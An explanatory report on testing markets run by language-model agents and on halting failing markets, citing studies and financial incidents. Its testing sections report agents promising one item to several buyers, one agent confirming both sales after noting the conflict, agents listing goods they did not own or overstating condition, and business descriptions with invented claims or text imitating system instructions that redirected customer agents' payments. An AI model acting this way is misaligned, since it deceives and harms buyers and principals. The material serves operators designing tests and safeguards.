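Agents in a market can negotiate until they agree, or each can submit a proposal to a fixed program that carries out the rest of the procedure. The evidence favours using the program for the final decision. A program always applies the stopping rule, and persuasive messages can't change its votes. If a model makes a mistake, it produces one bad proposal instead of stalling the whole group.

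A panel of seven agents that judges deliveries, with at most two of them faulty, could work like this:

1. Each agent submits a verdict from a fixed list, with references to the evidence, by a deadline.
2. The market's record-keepers use an ordinary agreement protocol to fix the list of submissions, so everyone counts the same votes.
3. A program accepts a verdict only if it leads by more than two votes. A result of five to two passes, and four to three goes to a person.

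If the agents are deciding on a price, the third step would be to take the filtered mean. Because the program filters one agreed list, equivocation no longer matters and a single round is enough.

Negotiation is still useful because agents can point out evidence that others missed, as the weaker agents' improvement in the 500-problem test suggests. They can also find a compromise on delivery dates and price that no fixed rule would have proposed. The market can allow a discussion before the deadline and record each agent's answer before and after the discussion. If five agents start with "broken" and four switch after reading one message, the operator has good reason to look at that message before anyone receives a refund.

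None of the experiments gave honest agents a reason to want a particular result, but agents in a market often have one. A buyer's agent that believes a component is worth $21 may report $18 because its principal gains from a lower price, and doing so would break no rule of the protocol. If all seven purchasing agents work for buyers, they may all report low, and the filter will keep the middle of seven biased reports. A panel that sets a price or judges a delivery should therefore consist of agents whose principals gain nothing from the outcome. If that is impossible, bids that commit each principal to trade at the price it names are safer than opinions about what the price should be.

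## Testing a market of agents before real money enters

The agents in those experiments had nothing to sell. Before opening a market, the operator also needs to know how agents behave when they hold goods, face a deadline or serve a principal who wants to cheat. The operator can test this fairly cheaply by running the market with simulated money first, although that can't answer every question.

A useful test has three stages. The agents first trade under ordinary instructions, then under the same instructions with sales targets and deadlines, and finally alongside agents instructed to exploit them. Each stage starts from an identical copy of the market, so any difference in behaviour comes from the instructions or from chance. Throughout the test, the operator records who owns each item, what condition it is in and who has been promised it, and checks every claim the agents make against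 that record. Without the record, the operator couldn't distinguish the sale of a nonexistent camera from a real sale.

### Five models in a simulated second-hand market

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated market similar to Craigslist or Facebook Marketplace. Each of its 100 agents had an invented owner, a few items from real eBay listings, something to buy and a maximum price for it. The agents could post listings, haggle, arrange a meeting or a shipment, confirm a sale and rate each other. The researchers ran three of these markets for 30 simulated days, with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one, its smaller GPT-5.4-mini in another and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the third.

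They then copied each of the three markets as it stood on day 30 and ran every copy for seven more days. In each copy, one of five models took control of the same 20 agents under one of three sets of instructions, while the other 80 agents carried on as before. This made 45 continuations, one for each combination of market, model and instructions.

The ordinary instructions required agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. Under deadline pressure, the 20 agents also had to complete three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, and to raise $400 for a debt. The added instructions repeated that they could sell only their own goods. The hostile instructions named six tactics, such as listing goods the agent didn't own, exaggerating the condition of goods and pressing buyers to confirm before inspecting. Wang and colleagues kept the original honesty requirement,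 so each hostile agent had conflicting instructions.

The table shows how often the tested agents tried to promise one item to several buyers. It also shows the share of their agreed sales that both sides confirmed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

| Tested model | Double promises, ordinary | Double promises, deadlines | Bad sales, ordinary | Bad sales, hostile |
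|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 30 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 15 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 37 | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 12 | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 13 | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 71 | 107 | 15.4% | 33.4% |

All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers even without pressure. Deadlines raised the total from 71 attempts to 107. Busier sellers have more chances to make this mistake, but the tested sellers' agreed sales grew by only 18%, which explains only part of the increase. The overall share of bad sales went from 15.4% to 13.8% under deadlines, a change small enough to be chance, so an operator that tracked only that figure would have missed the extra double promises.

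In one case, a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. The agent noted a "potential double sale situation" in its recorded reasoning, then confirmed both sales.

Sellers could see their earlier commitments, but the market never explicitly marked an item as promised or sold. Under ordinary instructions, an agent's view of the market showed two or more accepted deals for the same listing on 207 occasions. In 34 of those cases, the agent accepted or countered another offer on that listing. Telling agents to be honest therefore isn't enough, because an agent can try to follow that instruction and still lose track of what it has promised.

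The models differed more in the hostile stage. GPT-5.4 went from four attempts to list unowned goods or overstate their condition to 746, and 649 of these followed recorded reasoning about the tactic. GPT-5.5 made five such attempts under hostile instructions, down from twelve under ordinary ones. GPT-5.4-mini listed goods it didn't own 22 times in each stage, and its reasoning never mentioned ownership. Checking listings against the ownership record would catch this, but an operator that looked only for a change between the stages, or only for bad intentions in the reasoning, would pass GPT-5.4-mini.

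### What a reservation rule would prevent

BazaarBench's platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Wang and colleagues left reserving items to the sellers because people on real second-hand sites often arrange sales through messages. A market can instead use a fixed program to mark the item as taken and refuse further acceptances. Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the bad sales gives an idea of how much this would help.

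| Problem with the confirmed sale | Ordinary | Hostile | Would reserving the item prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller had already sold the item to someone else | 126 | 176 | Yes |
| The seller never had the item | 13 | 73 | No, unless the market also checks that the item exists |
| The item was available but in worse condition than stated | 2 | 121 | No |
| Total | 141 | 370 | |

By this count, the rule could have prevented 89% of bad sales under ordinary instructions but at most 48% under hostile ones. The share of agreed sales that were bad would have fallen from 15.4% to about 1.6% under ordinary instructions, and from 33.4% to about 17.5% under hostile ones. The estimates for hostile instructions are probably too optimistic, because the seller had also overstated the item's condition in 50 of the 176 repeat sales, and a hostile agent prevented from selling the same phone twice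 could still list one that doesn't exist.

The reservation has to cover the item itself, not just the listing. One GPT-5.4-mini seller sold a phone charger and then listed the same charger again. Three more buyers agreed to buy it, and the platform recorded all three sales as completed. Closing the new listing after the first acceptance would still have let one of those three sales go through, so each item needs its own entry in the record, and every listing has to point to that entry.

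Reservation doesn't cover promises made on other sites or defects in the goods, so the market still needs independent checks and escrow. The operator should also keep counting the attempts that the program blocks, because they show what the agent would do in a market without the rule.

### Why a completed sale proves little

The platform recorded 86% of agreed deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under hostile ones. The two markets look almost equally healthy if judged by completions alone.

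One reason is that buyers learned very little from inspections. When a buyer met the seller and inspected an item, the inspection tool returned a quality score stored with the listing. If the seller had no such item, the platform had drawn that score from the range the seller claimed, so inspecting a nonexistent vacuum cleaner listed as "like new" would return a "like new" score. Of the 16,396 inspections with a stored score, 16,357 agreed with the seller's description.

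Under hostile instructions, inspection returned a score below the seller's claim in 38 deals that involved a tested agent, and buyers cancelled 31 of them. Wang and colleagues estimated that if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused a bad item, 70% of agreed deals would have been completed under ordinary instructions and 56% under hostile ones.

Truthful inspection would also have removed nearly all the financial gain from cheating. By the platform's records, a tested agent earned an average of $20.19 in the week under ordinary instructions and $32.80 under hostile ones. With truthful inspection, the figures would have been $17.65 and $18.18. These earnings depend heavily on how the calculation treats a few implausibly high purchase costs, so the completion figures are better evidence. The estimate also assumes that buyers never accept a scratched phone at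 a discount, though real buyers sometimes would.

An operator should test its own tools before it tests any agents. Here, it could have listed a few items that didn't exist and checked whether inspection exposed them.

### Fast offers and false credentials

Buyers' agents can also choose badly when every seller is honest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents, which ran Mexican restaurants or contracting firms. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, question the businesses, compare offers and pay.

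A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. When the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who paid $11 gained $11 if the purchase met every requirement, but lost $11 if the restaurant lacked the required outdoor seating.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that limited its reasoning, and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

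Agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. Bansal and colleagues report that agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which they describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. However, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors in their tests, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls below that range.

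The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 choices in each setting. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the businesses were identical. If they were identical in this test too, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first offer. The result would then show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not that they would turn down a better offer they had already received. An operator can delay the best offer by a few seconds to test whether agents accept a worse one first. If they do, the market can collect offers until a deadline and present them together in random order.

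Bansal and colleagues also had one business add false or hostile text to its description. Some versions claimed invented awards or thousands of happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive versions imitated system instructions telling the agent whom to choose.

| Customer's model | Invented awards, reviews and warnings | Text that imitates instructions |
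|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version drew payments away from honest restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often redirected every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, especially from awards and reviews | Often redirected every payment |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

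The two published accounts don't fully agree. The text of Microsoft's web summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, names Sonnet 4 as the most resistant model, but the chart shows Sonnet 4.5. A caption in the summary calls GPT-4.1 significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the paper describes the two as similarly resilient. Both accounts show a large gap between the most and least resistant models. A market that lets customers bring their own agents will probably have some from each end of that range, so it should test its listings and rules with a weak model as well as a strong one.

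### Real goods at Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to trade on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

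Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and carried out the deals from only one. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Every copy had the same people and possessions, so Anthropic could compare what the two models got for the same item.

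An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across 161 items that sold more than once, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

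The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Operators therefore have to measure prices directly, because they can't rely on complaints to reveal that some customers are getting worse ones.

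Honest agents made odd mistakes too. One bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, claimed to have just moved into a new home.

The trial provides little evidence about fraud. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Anthropic was also testing its own products. For an operator, the most useful part is probably the method of running several copies of a market that differ only in the model.

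### Whether the market finds the right price

A market can also fail when every promise is sound, if buyers and sellers who would both gain from trading don't trade. Struski, Swistak and colleagues tested for this failure in a double auction, the arrangement most stock exchanges use (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, September 2026). Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when someone accepts the best price on the other side.

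Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers had private minimum prices at the same steps. At $2.00, six buyers were willing to buy and six sellers to sell. Those six trades would create a total gain of $7.50, the most this market could produce. No trader knew the others' limits, but economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people who trade this way get close to the ideal price within a few rounds.

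Struski and colleagues ran ten five-round markets with each of three models. The spread in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Spread, round 1 to round 5 | Share of possible gains in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
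| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |

None of the models matched the human traders, whose prices ended within about 7 cents of the ideal. GPT-5.4 agents still missed a third of the possible gains, about $2.50, in the last round. They usually improved the best price by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close, so many rounds ended before they had traded. Each round allowed 300 turns, and longer rounds might have produced more trades. But a slow market is itself a problem on a real exchange, because traders have to act on unreliable prices in the meantime.

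The smallest model did best, which surprised the researchers. They warn against concluding that smaller models make better traders, because they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size. The human figures also appear to come from a single session, so a repeat with other people might have narrowed the gap.

The result also makes collusion harder to detect. Some earlier studies treated prices above the competitive level, together with tiny price cuts, as signs that agents were colluding. Struski and colleagues point out that this assumes honest agents would reach the competitive price, and the honest agents in their study often did not. An operator should first measure what the same agents charge when they cannot coordinate, and use that as its baseline.

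### What these tests leave out

The owners in BazaarBench were fictional, with personalities written by language models, so nobody lost money, complained to the platform or rewrote an agent's instructions after a bad week. The hostile agents worked from a list of six tactics, but a real criminal would look for others, such as returning under a new name, as the fraudster in the Lemon Market did.

Wang and colleagues ran each of their 45 combinations only once, so their margins of error account for which 20 agents they tested but not for how much the results might change if the week were run again. When they gave a model the same input again, it chose a different action 4% to 8% of the time, and such differences can build up over thousands of decisions. Bansal and colleagues ran each setting five times.

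GPT-5 decided whether the agents in BazaarBench had confirmed sales too early, shared private information in messages or made false claims about their reputations. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 188. But GPT-5 could see which model it was grading and what instructions that model had, which may have influenced its decisions. The figures on double promises are more reliable because they come from ownership records. Of the 71 attempted double promises under ordinary instructions, the platform failed to block 68, and these appear in those records.

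**Dated models.** Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* was available by October 2025, and the version of GPT-5.5 in BazaarBench dates from April 2026. Their scores can help an operator decide what to test, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model now. Retesting isn't very expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that grading all 48 of their runs cost about $6,500, or $135 each. Adding a model takes nine continuations, so grading it might cost around $1,200, plus the cost of the agents' own model calls.

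### Pass conditions for an operator

An operator should choose its pass conditions before the test, so that it isn't tempted to excuse a disappointing result. The conditions below are suggestions for a market in ordinary second-hand goods. A market for cars would need stricter ones.

| Measure | How to test it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Completed double sales | Count them in the ownership record in all three stages | None in 3,000 agreed sales; a single one means the reservation program has a fault |
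| Attempted double promises | Count the attempts the program blocks | At most 1 per 100 agreed sales under ordinary instructions, and at most 2 under deadlines |
| Inspection | List 100 items that are missing, broken or wrongly described | Inspection exposes all 100 |
| Losses to hostile sellers | Give a fifth of the agents hostile instructions | No seller receives payment for an item that failed inspection or never arrived |
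| Choice between offers | Delay the best offer by a few seconds | Agents choose it at least 95% of the time |
| Manipulative descriptions | Compare false claims and imitation instructions with honest text, using both a weak and a strong model | The dishonest seller's share of sales rises by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Gains from trade | Give the agents known price limits | The market realises at least 90% of the possible gains by the last round |
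| Differences between agents | Sell the same items in parallel markets with different models | The operator publishes the average price gap, so customers can judge their agents |

The models in BazaarBench would fail the second condition by a wide margin. They made about 8 attempts per 100 agreed sales under ordinary instructions and about 10 under deadlines. The best model, GPT-5.4, still made between 3 and 4 under ordinary instructions. An operator with a working reservation program might still admit these models, but it should know how heavily it depends on that program.

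The figure of 3,000 sales comes from the probability of seeing no failures in a test. If each sale independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in N sales is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So 300 sales without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, a market with a million sales a year could have 1,000 failures. Sales within one market also influence each other, so 3,000 sales spread over ten separately built markets are better evidence than 3,000 in one.

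A market that passes can open to a small group of real customers, with a limit of perhaps $100 per agent and every payment held in escrow. The operator should keep comparing claims with records during this trial, and repeat the simulated stages whenever it changes a model, an instruction or a market rule.

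## Detecting a failure and stopping the market

A market that has passed its tests can still fail during normal trading, often without any dishonest participant. The operator then has to notice the failure, stop trading before losses grow, and reopen the market without undoing sales that people rely on.

### A $23 million book about flies

In 2011, two Amazon sellers drove up the price of a textbook by each basing its price on the other's. According to Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the sellers repriced once a day, one at 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other at 1.270589 times, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, a little over seven weeks. The $100 is an assumption, because Eisen didn't see the loop begin. The first seller went back to $106.23 once somebody noticed.

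In a loop of this kind, the price keeps rising if the product of the two factors is above 1 and keeps falling if it is below 1. Two sellers that each undercut the other by 1% multiply the price by about 0.98 per round, which halves it in 35 rounds.

No single step in the Amazon loop was extreme, so a rule that rejected daily rises of more than 30% would have allowed them all. A ceiling based on something outside the loop would have worked better. Used copies of the same book started at $35.54, and a loop that began at $100 would have hit a ceiling of ten times that used price in its sixth round.

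### Five firms in a price war

Prices can also collapse. In a second experiment by Karten and colleagues, whose Lemon Market tested fraud under false names, five firms, each run by a language-model agent, sold identical goods for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads and a tax on its cash. It went bankrupt when its cash fell below zero. Customers looked at the prices of one, three or five firms chosen at random and bought from the cheapest.

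The table gives the results when customers compared three prices. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, so each rate covers 15 firms.

| Model running all five firms | Bankruptcy rate | Firms bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 of 15 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 of 15 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 | 1.94 |

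Customers gained only briefly from the price war, because the survivors charged more than three times their costs once their rivals had gone.

An operator that watched only for sales below cost could miss the early stages. The market averaged 30 customers a day. If each bought one unit, the five firms together needed about 33 cents above cost on every sale to pay their overheads. At a price of $1.20, every sale would look profitable, but the firms as a group would still run out of money.

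Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one price, giving three of the five firms this instruction kept bankruptcy rates between 13% and 20% for all three models. When customers compared three prices, the Gemini market's bankruptcy rate fell to 7% only when all five firms followed the instruction. When customers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then gets every sale, and the others pay overheads with no income.

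Showing customers more prices therefore made collapse more likely, although it usually helps buyers. Karten and colleagues expect real markets to be more fragile than their simulation. That isn't obvious, because real goods differ, and a customer who prefers one shop's delivery times may not switch shops to save a cent.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund firm started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders raised the volume by passing contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster as the market got worse.

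By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), sellers other than short-term traders had sold more than 80,000 contracts net by then, while the corresponding buyers had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then recovered.

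When trading paused, some selling pressure eased and buyers came back, even though the seller stayed in the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. Slides by the two US regulators responsible, SEC and CFTC (2010), also date the rebound from the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though one event can't show what would have happened without it.

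The pause covered only the futures, and a second crisis in individual shares lasted until about 3 p.m. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* counts more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote that there was no single culprit. The large sale hit a market already nervous about Europe and short of buyers.

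### One old server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because a technician forgot to update one of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The servers split customers' large orders into small ones and sent those to the market. Knight had stopped using one function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. On the eighth server, that signal still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

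On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The server kept sending small orders for each one without registering that the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales.

Knight's eight servers gave it more capacity but no fault tolerance, because each could send orders to the market without a vote by the others. The seven correct servers therefore had no way to block the eighth's orders.

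Knight had several chances to limit the damage:

- An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop anything. At the day's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.
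- Nothing compared the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. A program that refused to buy more shares than the customer had ordered would have caught the fault immediately.
- Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The last mistake is a reason to stop a faulty system before diagnosing it. Knight had no written procedure for when its technicians should disconnect one. It later paid $12 million in the first case under a rule on brokers' risk controls (SEC, 2013).

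### The liquidations of October 2025

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. With $1,000 of collateral, a trader can hold a $10,000 position, and a price fall of about 10% uses up the collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains that exchanges protect themselves by liquidating such positions, or closing them by force. The forced sales can push the price down and trigger more liquidations.

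White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* reports that Donald Trump announced a further 100% tariff on China at 4:50 p.m. in New York (20:50 UTC) on 10 October 2025. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that crypto markets trade around the clock without the automatic halts of stock exchanges.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated how strong the chain reaction was on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced sale. Let λ (lambda) be the dollars of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. An initial V dollars of forced selling leads to a total of V(1 + λ + λ² + …) = V / (1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the total is twice the initial amount, and at λ = 1 it grows without limit. Garcia Seuma's two main estimates of λ during the crash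 were roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial $100 of forced selling led to a total of about $111 to $125.

One of these estimates compares $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with $733 million over nearly 16 hours. It counts all sales in that half hour as part of the initial shock, so it would miss a chain reaction that ended within minutes. The other multiplies the effect of forced sales on the price by the amount of forced selling that a given price fall caused. The result for the same half hour was 0.195, which makes a strong chain reaction on Hyperliquid less likely.

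The exchange's design probably kept λ low. A backstop fund took over 63% of the forced sales after the announcement, so they never reached the order book. In the worst minute it took $576 million out of $641 million. Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange forcibly closes profitable positions to cover losses on the other side. It closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader who held such a position as insurance against losses elsewhere could lose that insurance just when those losses came.

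Most accounts agree that the tariff news set off the crash but disagree about how much Binance, the largest crypto exchange, made it worse. Cryptonewz (2026) reports Binance's explanation that the news hit a market with heavy borrowing and few buyers. Binance admits two faults. According to AMBCrypto, transfers between customers' accounts slowed from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC, and the prices Binance used for three tokens were wrong from 21:36 to 22:15. One of those tokens, USDe, is meant to stay at $1 but fell to $0.65 on Binance, according to CoinGecko.

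Critics quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* argue that nobody would have lost a position over USDe if exchanges had taken its price from the deepest markets. They also say that failing connections stopped professional traders from moving funds to Binance to buy.

On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling after the announcement was over by 21:20, so Binance's wrong prices can't have caused that part. The transfer fault began one minute before Hyperliquid's worst minute, so timing alone doesn't rule out that it contributed. Binance says that about 75% of liquidations came before its price errors, but outsiders have little way to check this. Garcia Seuma's earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that Binance no longer provides its detailed liquidation files. Nobody has measured the feedback between exchanges, which could have been much stronger than the feedback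 within one exchange.

### Limits, caps, pauses and cancellations

Each of these failures calls for a different tool:

| Tool | What it does | Where it would have helped or did help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Rejects orders outside a set range | The Amazon loop, the penny trades of 2010 | Blocks honest trades if the true price has moved |
| Position cap | Refuses new orders once a firm's total exposure reaches a limit | Knight Capital | Fails if it ignores orders still waiting, or if a firm can spread trades over several accounts |
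| Pause | Stops trading for seconds or minutes after a large move | The E-Mini in 2010 | Other markets keep trading |
| Cancellation | Reverses trades afterwards | The penny trades of 2010 | Traders can't rely on a trade until they know it will stand |

A cap is usually the least disruptive protection, because it stops one faulty agent and lets everyone else continue. A fixed program has to enforce it. Knight Capital instead relied on a person watching a screen that didn't show the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

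The risk of cancellation can drive buyers away during a crash. Suppose a trader buys a $40 share for $5 and sells it for $9 a minute later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has to buy a replacement for $40 and loses $31. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, cites anecdotal evidence that some firms switched off their programs on 6 May because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel. An operator can avoid this by publishing its cancellation threshold in advance. It should also cancel only sales of goods that haven't shipped, because reversing the record of a sale doesn't return the goods.

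After the 2010 crash, US regulators and exchanges chose to pause trading in individual shares whose price moved too far, as the SEC described at the time. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for such "deep breath mechanisms" to give buyers time to return. The pauses caused problems on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them interrupted trading. Many of these pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price those funds while some of the underlying shares weren't trading.

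### The rush to trade before a halt

A halt that traders can see coming gives them a reason to sell early. Suppose trading stops after a 10% fall and the price is already down 8%. An agent whose principal needs cash today can't risk being unable to sell, so it sells immediately, which pushes the price closer to the 10% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's stock exchanges provided the best-known example in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January and again on 7 January, the market reached 5%, paused, reopened and fell to 7% within minutes. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

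The example doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush, because bad news could have produced the same falls. The American thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the US market hit the first threshold on four days but never reached the second, although the news was at least as alarming. This fits the idea that China's thresholds were too close together, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

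Attackers can also trigger a halt on purpose. In the Uniswap pool with 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens, a bot can raise the price by 10% by adding about $976 and taking out 0.465 ether. That ether is worth about $931 at the old price, so stopping the market would cost the bot roughly $45 before fees. A small market should therefore base its pauses on the median price across several markets, or on an average over several minutes.

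### What a halt gives up

In the language of agreement protocols, a halt sacrifices liveness to preserve safety. Stopping the market prevents anyone from selling the camera twice, but it also prevents anyone from buying it. Protocols for partial synchrony halt automatically when too few votes arrive. Ethereum took a middle course during its finality failures in 2023, accepting transactions that it couldn't yet make irreversible.

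Traders can lose money during a halt even if the record stays consistent. A borrower can't add collateral while the market is stopped, and if the price keeps falling elsewhere, the market may liquidate the position as soon as it reopens. An hour's halt does little harm in a market for second-hand cameras, so the operator should stop at the first sign of a double sale. In leveraged trading, a short pause is safer than a long one, and it works best if the other large markets pause too.

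### Restarting

The rules should make it easier to stop the market than to reopen it. If up to two of seven record-keepers may be faulty, any three could be allowed to pause trading, because at least one of them is honest. Reopening should require the usual quorum of five, so that two groups can't reopen the market from different versions of the record.

The authoritative record is the latest one that includes every sale with a valid certificate. Because quorums overlap, any five record-keepers that compare records will include at least one honest signer of every such sale. Deleting a certified sale because it was embarrassing or expensive is a cancellation and should follow the published rule for cancellations.

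On 14 September 2021, bots flooded the Solana blockchain with transactions during a token sale. Many record-keepers ran out of memory, and the network stopped for about 17 hours. No single company could order a restart, so the operators discussed the problem online, installed corrected software and agreed to continue from the last confirmed point in the record. The network resumed once record-keepers with at least 80% of the deposited money were ready. Any two groups of that size would share at least 60% of the deposited money, which leaves a wide margin against two competing restarts. However, the threshold also meant that slow operators with just over 20% could have kept the market closed.

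Exchanges that were half finished when trading stopped need rules of their own. For the camera sale, these would be reasonable:

| State when the market stopped | What should happen at the restart |
|---|---|
| An order was waiting | Cancel it and let the agent submit a new one, because the old price may be out of date |
| A had reserved the camera but not paid | Start the ten minutes again |
| A's money was in escrow and the seller hadn't shipped | Keep the money there and extend the deadline by the length of the halt |
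| The parcel was on its way | Let it arrive, and give A the full three days to object after the restart |
| The sale was complete | Leave it alone |

A swap with another blockchain is harder to protect, because the other blockchain doesn't stop. Suppose A has locked dollars on the blockchain that fails and B has locked ether on one that still works. The dollar blockchain goes down at hour 35 of the swap and returns at hour 52. A uses the secret at hour 36 to take the ether. B now has the secret but can't claim the dollars before the deadline at hour 48. When the dollar blockchain returns, A may be able to take the dollars back too. If the dollar contract counts blocks instead of hours, the count stops with the blockchain, and B still has time to claim. But the same contract on the ether blockchain would keep counting, so the agents have to set the two deadlines far enough apart to allow for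 one blockchain stopping for a day.
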